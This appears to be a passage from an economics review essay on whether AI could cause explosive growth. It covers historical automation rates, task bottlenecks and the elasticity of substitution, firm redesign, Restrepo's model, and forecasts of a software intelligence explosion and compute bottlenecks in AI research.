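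The other suggestion is that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together. A nurse with good AI tools might look after twice as many patients. This would matter most if some tasks are never automated, because growth would then settle at the rate people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti split a partly automated task into subtasks and count the machine's part as automation, which would hide much of this effect. The near-zero baseline since 1950 is therefore only weak evidence that machines rarely help people in this way.

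### Whether general-purpose AI breaks the trend

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks the historical pace of automation no longer applies because AI shifted about a decade ago from systems built for a single task to systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. McCluskey points instead to the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and expects physical work to follow. McCluskey thinks robots' software can now learn well enough, and that what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and interprets the slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later.

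McCluskey is right that data ending in 2023 can't show how later AI systems affect the pace of automation. The second simulation also isn't really the upper limit that Jones and Tonetti suggest it is, because the computer industry is only the fastest of the few cases they studied, all of them from the past.

Such a break, however, would require machines to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year to bring the human share from 19% in 2023 down to 1% in 2030. That is about 20 times the historical pace and eight times the computer industry's. McCluskey's argument requires the break only for the tasks that growth depends on, which lowers the required speed somewhat. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning about such timetables, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles raced across the desert in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's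 research agency.

Learning that carries over between tasks may also help less with the last ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. In the early years, the pace of automation depends partly on how useful data from one task is for others. But even if machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. This result is theoretical, and growth can still explode in the same model, but it shows that general-purpose learning doesn't guarantee a quick end to the bottlenecks.

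The best evidence on physical work partly supports both sides. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and language models could do, at least to some extent, tasks that take up about 80% of working time. That range is much broader than the historical trend would suggest, and it fits McCluskey's picture of general-purpose machines. But robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled environments, and they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

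Anthropic also estimates that, of the physical work still beyond robots, about 2% has come within their reach each year. This is close to Jones and Tonetti's pace, although theirs measures what machines actually do rather than what they can do. If robot prices keep falling as they have, robots will be competitive at 10% of job tasks in about 40 years. A mass-produced general-purpose robot could break that trend, because one design would serve many kinds of work. For McCluskey's forecast to come true, that has to happen within about four years.

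## Can firms work around the tasks AI cannot do?

Even if automating the remaining tasks takes a long time, firms may find ways to need less of that work. A hospital that is short of nurses could free them from paperwork, or change how it treats patients so that patients need less nursing. Some of the work that people still do may also matter little for growth.

### More time for what remains

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the qualities of a product's tasks are multiplied together, and considers what workers do with the time machines free up. In the model, which Imas explains step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among a job's tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time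 for each of the others and does them better.

Take a job with ten tasks and a worker with ten hours. Each task gets one hour. If an hour's work has a quality of 1, output is ten ones multiplied together, which is 1. Machines then take over five tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker now has two hours for each of the other five, which doubles their quality, and output rises to 2⁵, or 32. Output rises even if the machines are worse than the worker was, as long as they are more than half as good. In general, if machines do k of n tasks at θ times the worker's original quality, output changes by this factor:

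θ^k × (n/(n−k))^(n−k)

In the example, automating a single task raises output from 1 to only 2.6. If each machine costs the equivalent of 3 units of output, automating one task loses money, while automating five costs 15 and gains 31. Firms may therefore wait and then automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

The last task in a job is the hardest to automate. A worker with only one task left spends all ten hours on it instead of one and does it ten times as well as before, so a machine that only matches the worker's earlier performance would cut output by 90%. But automating the last task saves the whole wage, and Imas argues that this gives firms a strong reason to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking.

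A 32-fold gain is unrealistic, because the model lets quality rise in proportion to time without limit. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can spend more time on strategy. Doubling that time probably won't make the strategy twice as good. If quality has a maximum and the worker was already at 90% of it on every task, perfect work on the remaining five would raise output by only 69%. Some tasks also take a fixed amount of time. A nurse watching over a patient overnight has to be there all night, however few other tasks the nurse has. Once machines do everything else, better AI can't free up any more of the worker's time, so the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks stops growing.

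### Designing the task away

A firm can also reorganise production so that nobody has to do the task. The classic example is the electrification of American factories, which David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Older factories ran on steam or water power, which reached the machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. At first, manufacturers mostly attached electric motors to the shafts they already had. In the 1920s, many built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. These plants did not need strong walls to hold up shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of production. The new layout made much of the work of carrying materials back and forth unnecessary.

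After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Electric factories also used less energy, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) treats this as less important than the extra output they got from the same capital and labour.

Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and factory wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in about a decade, which gave firms another reason to economise on labour. Factories had begun to electrify in the 1880s, but the redesign took a long time because replacing a plant that still worked was rarely profitable.

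The telephone company AT&T took even longer to automate the work of its switchboard operators. It needed nearly 90 years, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, although it had plenty of capital and controlled its own network. Connecting calls affected so much of the business that AT&T had to reorganise around the new equipment, and even then automation was profitable only in larger markets. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a similar problem with AI in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*. Better predictions lead one department to vary its decisions more, which causes trouble for departments that depend on those decisions.

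*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how a firm might reorganise office work around AI. Suppose a data scientist finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does only the drafting, the data scientist still has to find and analyse the data, then check the draft. If AI does all three steps, the data scientist checks only the final report. The firm may therefore give AI a step that the data scientist does better, because stopping for human work in the middle costs the firm more than the occasional mistake.

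In this model, small improvements in AI may change little until it can reliably do a longer run of steps, and then the whole job changes. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Workers may keep doing some tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group therefore achieves little, while automating the rest achieves much more.

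Demirer and colleagues also find less AI use in occupations where the steps AI can do are scattered through the working day than in those where the steps come one after another. This fits their theory, but the evidence is tentative because they used a GPT model to work out the order of the steps in each occupation.

### Firms built around AI

The most radical redesign is a firm with no human workers. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate it because they picture a very clever assistant. Patel thinks the greater advantage is that firms can copy, merge and scale up digital workers. A company with one excellent AI manager could run as many copies of it as it could afford.

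*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI agents working through shared technical standards could make coordination much cheaper and so change which activities firms keep in-house. But this depends on whether someone can check the agents' work and assign blame when a failure spreads from one agent to another. If that becomes too hard, or if liability falls on a few large companies, the work may return to central control. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open which institutions such markets would need.

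Even enthusiasts expect people to keep some roles for a while. In *Looking back from 2041*, a speculative scenario, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Later companies automate all their management but keep human boards, and many employ people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

The best existing examples are "dark warehouses", which run around the clock with very few people. Imas points out that they look nothing like ordinary warehouses because their owners designed them for machines from the start. They show that redesign can remove most of the human work from a physical business, though moving boxes is much easier to standardise than caring for patients.

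### Short-run and long-run substitution

How easily AI can replace other inputs therefore depends on how much time firms have to reorganise. In the short run, a firm must work with its existing buildings, jobs and procedures, and if every step is necessary, its σ is close to zero. In the long run, the firm can redesign its product, or its customers can move to a firm that has done so. Demirer and colleagues show mathematically that an economy can have a σ above zero even if no firm can substitute one input for another, because different firms use AI to different extents.

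An estimate of σ based on today's arrangements may therefore be too low for the long run. Automating all cognitive work would raise output by only 19% at σ = 0.3, but would make it 2.6 times as large if redesign raised σ to 0.7.

This only partly answers Jones and Tonetti. Their evidence covers about 70 years, long enough for firms to redesign a great deal, and computers' share of income still fell after 2000. To overturn their result, AI would have to allow kinds of redesign that earlier machines did not. It might do so, because earlier machines could rarely complete a whole sequence of office work without a person stepping in partway through, but there is little evidence yet on how much this raises σ.

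### Work that growth can do without

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) questions whether all the remaining work is essential. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount or value of that work does too. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and customer support as examples. People would miss these if they became scarcer, but the scarcity would not be a crisis.

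Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. People's contribution is now added to the machines' rather than multiplied by it, so it matters less as Q grows, and output eventually grows as fast as computing power. Supplementary work doesn't slow this growth, because its price can't rise above the cost of having AI do it.

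In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is a bottleneck, so a fixed supply of hotel receptionists would eventually limit growth just as a fixed supply of electricity would. Restrepo's distinction between bottlenecks and other tasks is more realistic, and it undermines the strict weakest-link view that explosive growth can't begin until the last task is automated. It gives less support to the critical-capability view, because most of his bottlenecks involve physical work and his model doesn't predict when AI will be able to do that work.

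Customers who want a person to do the work are an obstacle to this route. Restrepo treats the "human touch" as something that enough computing power can make up for, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skill of the world's best and was available at any hour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that computing power can't replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They add that this may not matter for growth, which only requires AI to do enough tasks for output to keep rising. But they note that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. If customers insist on people in all three, work that looks supplementary today could become a large part of the economy.

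Bara (2025) raises a different objection in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, arguing that some physical bottlenecks may be too expensive, or even impossible, to automate. In Bara's numerical example, the economy has one cognitive task and one physical task, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines could do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years.

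These timelines depend on very rough assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, they would be about 3 and 27 years. Because Bara assumes σ is 1, output still grows by about 10% a year during the decades when people do all the physical work, and the physical bottleneck keeps workers' share of income at half. If σ were well below 1, the same bottleneck would bring growth almost to a halt, so Bara's argument supports the weakest-link view only with the low σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

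Cost is a more serious obstacle than impossibility, since robots can already do most kinds of physical task in limited settings. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that making an AI system nearly perfect costs far more than making it good, so it is often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and people do the rest. For computer vision, they estimate that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11% of the work, measured by wages. The share rises sharply if many firms use the same system and split its cost, which is how companies already sell most AI models. If machines became cheaper, firms could quickly automate the work that people do only because machines are expensive.

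### Telling essential tasks from customary ones

Many tasks seem essential only because laws require them or because firms and customers are used to them. A law that requires a doctor to sign every prescription limits output as much as a technical constraint does, but a legislature can repeal it. Waiting for concrete to set or a drug trial to finish is harder to avoid, and adding staff or reorganising the firm doesn't help much.

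The best way to find out whether a task is essential is to see what new firms do when it becomes expensive. Established firms have built their operations around the task, so they may keep paying for it even if it isn't essential. If new firms also keep paying for it, and it takes up a growing share of their costs, it probably is essential. If they drop it and still win customers with an equally good product, firms were doing it only out of custom. Where the law requires the task, new firms have to be compared with those in places where it doesn't.

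By this test, most of the picking that people do in warehouses already looks customary. A new hospital that kept its patients just as healthy with a tenth of the usual nurses would be much stronger evidence against the weakest-link view.

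## Why might automating AI research be enough?

Firms can redesign production to need less of the work that AI can't do. The critical-capability view relies instead on improving AI until little of that work is left. On this view, enormous numbers of AI systems would do AI research, the better AI they produced would speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slowed it down, and the resulting systems would then learn the remaining tasks.

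Until 2022, Cotra assumed that a transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Cotra then concluded that automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of more capable AI. If people working alone would need ten years to build an AI that can do a scientist's job, AI systems that made the field ten times as productive would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them. For example, Cotra thought an AI could speed up AI research enormously before it could learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do.

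### From a few researchers to millions

People close to the AI companies expect AI to be able to do this research soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought that an AI model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though he did not expect it in 2026. He expected this first with smaller models, because the most advanced ones cost far more and take a lot of human work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date for almost complete automation. That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more of the work AI can do as it improves.

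AI that could do the research would add many AI researchers, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people were already doing research on AI software, but most were not working on the most advanced systems.

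The number of AI copies may overstate how much research they do. If an AI has to think for several thousand seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects this thinking time to fall quickly once the systems exist. At the time, the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

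### When each improvement speeds up the next

Whether progress keeps accelerating after this initial jump in speed depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary company that has a fixed number of chips and a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers take two months and double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

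If the second doubling requires six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, so progress slows even though there are more researchers. If the third doubling then requires 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

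On the dividing line, each doubling requires twice as many papers as the last, so the second requires four. The research then gets harder exactly as fast as the number of researchers grows, and every doubling takes two months. Economists describe how fast research gets harder using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r is 1 on the dividing line, about 0.6 when each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it needs one and a half times as many.

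In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes a month, the later ones go as follows:

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 100 days |
| 1 | the same | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 5 days |

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which came from more and better chips as well as better software. But this progress would start from systems that can already do AI research.

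### Estimating the returns to research

To estimate r, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms of all kinds, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was about 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That suggests an r of about 4, although the number of graduates is a crude measure of research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

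Forethought then raises these figures by perhaps a factor of two because better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better ways of using a trained model. It raises them by perhaps another factor of two because efficiency figures don't count entirely new abilities. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in the past got more computing power every year, while a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the dividing line.

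No technology can keep r above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Forethought argues that this limit is probably far away. The first AI systems to automate AI research will have used vastly more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so it should be possible to make their learning much more efficient.

### How much progress fits into a year

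Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses these ideas to make a forecast. In its scenario, a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The company gets no more chips and never pauses for people to understand what is happening or check that it is safe.

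The forecast depends mainly on three estimates. The first is that automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The speedup is limited partly because the company still needs computing power to test its ideas. The second is that the returns to research are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is that software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, though this range involves a good deal of guesswork.

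With these estimates, the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year is about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years is about 20%. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into less than four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software together. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from the first version of ChatGPT.

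The 60% figure depends more on the initial jump in speed than on the feedback loop. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so getting three years of progress in one year from software alone requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. Forethought spreads its estimate of the initial speed-up evenly across a range on a logarithmic scale, and about 60% of that range is above sixfold. The loop then only has to keep progress from slowing much for a year. Getting ten years of progress in one year requires much more, because r has to stay high and the limits of software have to be far away.

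The chance that r is above 1 is also about 60%, but this follows directly from the range that Forethought chose. If both ends of that range were a third lower, progress would be more likely to slow down than to speed up. Forethought says it has little faith in the specific numbers and finds its broad conclusion more meaningful: AI progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is more aggressive, and Forethought's model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than their median scenario.

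### From AI research to the whole economy

Even a very fast feedback loop in AI software would not by itself show what happens to economic growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the model, AI does some of the work in four areas: research on AI software, research on computer hardware, research on everything else, and the production of goods and services.

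The model has two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, better software and chips let each dollar buy more AI labour, which does more research. In the economic kind, a richer economy can buy more chips. Even automating ordinary production therefore helps fund AI research.

Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, total research effort there rises by 0.2%. If r for hardware is 5, chips eventually become 1% better, which raises the amount of AI labour by another 1%. The first increase has then fully reproduced itself, and it can go on doing so indefinitely. The other sectors add to the effect, so the condition for explosive growth is a sum:

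r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + (r₃/ℓ)a₃ + a₄ > 1

Each a is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector: software research (1), hardware research (2), other research (3) or production (4). Each r measures the returns to research in that sector, and ℓ is labour's share of income. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy accumulates.

Using past data, Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other research. With labour's share at about 60%, the condition gives the following thresholds:

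| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Production only | about 100% |
| Other research only | not reached even at 100% |

Hardware matters most because chips have improved so much for each doubling of research effort. Software research, which is closest to what today's AI does well, only just reaches the threshold when AI does all of it. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation but may not produce one on its own, while fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically.

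Fully automating software research brings the sum to the threshold, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to cross it. Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation that assumes AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. In the simulation, the sum is about 1.3 and output becomes infinite within six years.

That result is sensitive to r for software. If r were 0.7 instead of 1, the sum would be about 1.03, and if it were 0.5, growth would not explode. A sum just above 1 may also matter very little in practice. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, that near the threshold output may take many decades to become infinite.

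Growth rises sharply as the sum approaches 1, because each improvement leads to further ones. If the sum is 0.5, these further rounds double the effect of an initial improvement, and if it is 0.9, they multiply it by ten. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is therefore enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating only another 5% would cause a growth explosion.

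A threshold of 13% is surprisingly low, and there is a historical reason to doubt it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over nearly half of all tasks in US business between 1950 and 2023, yet growth didn't explode. Perhaps those machines did too little of the research to start the feedback loop. But the threshold also depends on an assumption that rules out the weakest-link view.

### What bottlenecks do to the loop

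The thresholds assume that σ is 1, which means that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. Neither the model nor the six-year simulation therefore has bottlenecks, where a scarce task caps output. Forethought makes the same assumption about research labour and the computing power for experiments. In the summary, Davidson and colleagues describe bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI that could make growth from AI trail off.

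The cause is the Baumol effect. With σ below 1, the shares of tasks in the condition have to be replaced by shares of spending, and those can shrink even while AI does as many tasks as before. If all tasks matter equally and AI does a share a of them, then:

spending on AI's tasks ÷ spending on people's tasks = (a/(1−a))^(1/σ) ÷ (AI labour per human)^((1−σ)/σ)

AI labour per human is the amount of work AI does, measured in human workers, divided by the number of people working. Suppose AI's tasks account for half of all spending and σ is 0.3. If AI labour per human doubles and AI takes on no new tasks, their share of spending falls from 50% to about 17%, and another doubling reduces it to about 4%. The feedback loop weakens in proportion, because it depends on how much difference additional AI labour makes.

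AI can keep its share of spending only by taking over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth can continue despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to fall at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour per human grows. If σ were 1, the ratio wouldn't have to fall, but if σ were close to zero, it would have to fall almost as fast as AI labour per human grew.

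Suppose that AI labour per human doubles every year and σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. For automation to keep up, the ratio of tasks done by people to tasks done by machines must then shrink by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, each year. That is a fall of 38% a year. By their figures, people did 28% of tasks in 2000 and 19% in 2023, and machines did the rest, so the ratio fell from 0.39 to 0.23, or by about 2% a year. Automation at that pace could keep up with growth of only 3% a year in AI labour per human.

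Much of the dispute between the two views is about this gap between 2% and 38%. If automation continues at near its historical pace, bottlenecks will weaken the feedback loop long before growth explodes. If AI takes over a large part of the remaining tasks every year, bottlenecks still limit output at any given moment, but they don't last long enough to stop the acceleration.

The exact value of σ matters less here than for the size of a one-time gain. The ratio would have to fall by 29% a year at σ = 0.5 and by 19% a year at σ = 0.7, a value that might be reasonable if firms can redesign their work extensively. All these rates are many times faster than any in Jones and Tonetti's economy-wide data.

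The comparison is rough because the two measures of tasks differ. Jones and Tonetti count everything that machines of any kind do, including the work of tractors, while Davidson and colleagues count the tasks that AI takes over from today's workers. By the second measure, the automated share starts near zero, so the condition is easy to satisfy at first. For example, going from 1% of tasks to 2% halves the ratio. The condition gets harder to satisfy as automation proceeds, because halving the ratio eventually means automating half of the remaining tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, a 38% fall in the ratio would already require machines to take over about a third of the remaining tasks in one year.

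AI labour might also grow much faster than the example assumes. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Together these amount to roughly a tenfold increase each year. If AI labour grew that fast, the ratio would have to fall by 80% a year. A software intelligence explosion would increase AI labour even faster, so the ratio would have to fall faster too.

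### Where the condition is easiest to meet

AI research is a much more promising place for rapid automation than the economy as a whole. Suppose that AI does half of the tasks in AI research at the end of 2026 and, as METR projects, 99% of them around the end of 2032. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks would then fall by more than 50% a year. At σ = 0.3, that could be fast enough if AI labour tripled every year, but not if it grew tenfold every year. The starting point is only an illustration, but the example shows that the condition could plausibly hold in AI research while failing in most other industries.

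Progress in AI research could then accelerate while hospitals and building sites remained short of people. To transform the economy, the improved AI would also have to take over physical and personal work. This last step in the argument is the least developed. In a passage that Davidson and colleagues quote in their slides, Aschenbrenner grants that robotics may take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. He still expects automated AI engineers to solve all the remaining bottlenecks, but doesn't explain in that passage why skill at AI research should be enough.

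Other people who take explosive growth seriously put more weight on that gap. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* accepts that automating almost everything could have far less impact than automating everything, and that even AI scientists might have to wait for real-world experiments. It allows for people still having to do a few tasks, but only small and limited ones.

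Jones and Tonetti's 2% figure comes from machines that did little of the research into their own improvement, so it is a weak guide to machines that do all of it. Still, even if AI labour only doubled each year, the pace of automation would have to rise roughly twentyfold to meet the condition across the economy. Automated AI research is enough only if it causes most of that increase, in kinds of work very different from AI research.

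## Does AI research have bottlenecks of its own?

AI research may be easier to automate than nursing or construction, but it has bottlenecks of its own. However quickly AI writes code, the code still has to run on scarce chips, and the lab has to wait for the results and decide what to try next.

### The inputs to AI research

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They list four things that could still slow an automated lab: ideas get harder to find; experiments need chips and training needs data; some tasks may be hard to automate; and some steps take time.

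*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. AI systems doing the research would need chips too, so a company with a fixed stock would have to divide it between running them and running experiments.

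How much a lab learns from its chips depends on its judgement about which experiments to try, which people in the field call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill separately from coding. An AI model or a human expert proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI model, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of chip time. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 counts as having twice the expert's taste.

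The human level is the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times that level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.4, and the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final quality of their results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The test also supplies the problems and gives quick, clear feedback, so it doesn't measure whether AI is good at choosing problems or at judging a new method that only a huge training run could prove right.

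### How much the remaining tasks matter

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how much AI could speed up any field of research. The gain depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

In one example, a lab spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, and σ between research tasks is 0.5. AI then takes over a quarter of the people's tasks, and machines become infinitely good at everything they do. The tasks left to people used to cost three quarters of that two thirds, or half the budget. At σ = 0.5, research speeds up like the program in Amdahl's law, so making the other half instantaneous doubles the rate of progress. The lab can also move its whole budget to the remaining tasks and do twice as much of each, which doubles the rate again, to four times the original.

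If AI takes over 90% of the people's tasks instead, the rest used to cost a fifteenth of the budget, and progress becomes 15 × 15, or 225, times as fast. If it takes over none, even infinitely good machines make progress only 2.25 times as fast. In general, when machines become infinitely good at tasks that used to cost a share s of the budget, the rate of progress rises by this factor:

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

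Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative for a field if it makes the field progress ten times as fast. In the example, AI must take over about half of the people's tasks to do that, however good it is at them. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields gives some support for setting σ to 0.5, since it found roughly that value for the typical field. But that study looked at how members of human teams combine their work, which may be a poor guide to AI.

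The second doubling in the example also assumes that the lab can buy more of whatever is still scarce. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so if experiments are the scarce input, the lab gets only the first doubling. The gain then falls from 4 to 2 in one case and from 225 to 15 in the other.

Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up research enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and perhaps only modestly in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research produces software, but it also depends on experiments that run on chips, so how much AI could speed it up depends on whether better thinking can replace those chips.

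### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily labour can replace research compute, the computing power that developers use for experiments. They collected data on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data have gaps and cover 27 company-years in total.

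Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards chips. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from this relationship:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research (σ) at 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. If that is right, a large enough AI workforce could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

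But researchers may learn little from a small experiment about how a method works in the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which research needs experiments close to the size of the most advanced training runs. They measure the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

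The two versions give different results because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. In both versions, a growing share of spending went to compute. If companies spend a growing share on something as it gets cheaper, that is a sign they can easily substitute it for other inputs. But training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell, so the cost of one experiment at that scale rose even faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share on something despite its rising cost probably can't do without it.

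Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate falls to about 1.5 if they use only data since 2020, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, if they calculate compute prices differently. In their later paper with Cunningham, they call these findings inconclusive.

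The choice between the two versions matters a great deal. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that unlikely, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

### Do experiments have to be large?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same is true of AI research, it argued, an intelligence explosion would stop before AI software became even ten times as efficient.

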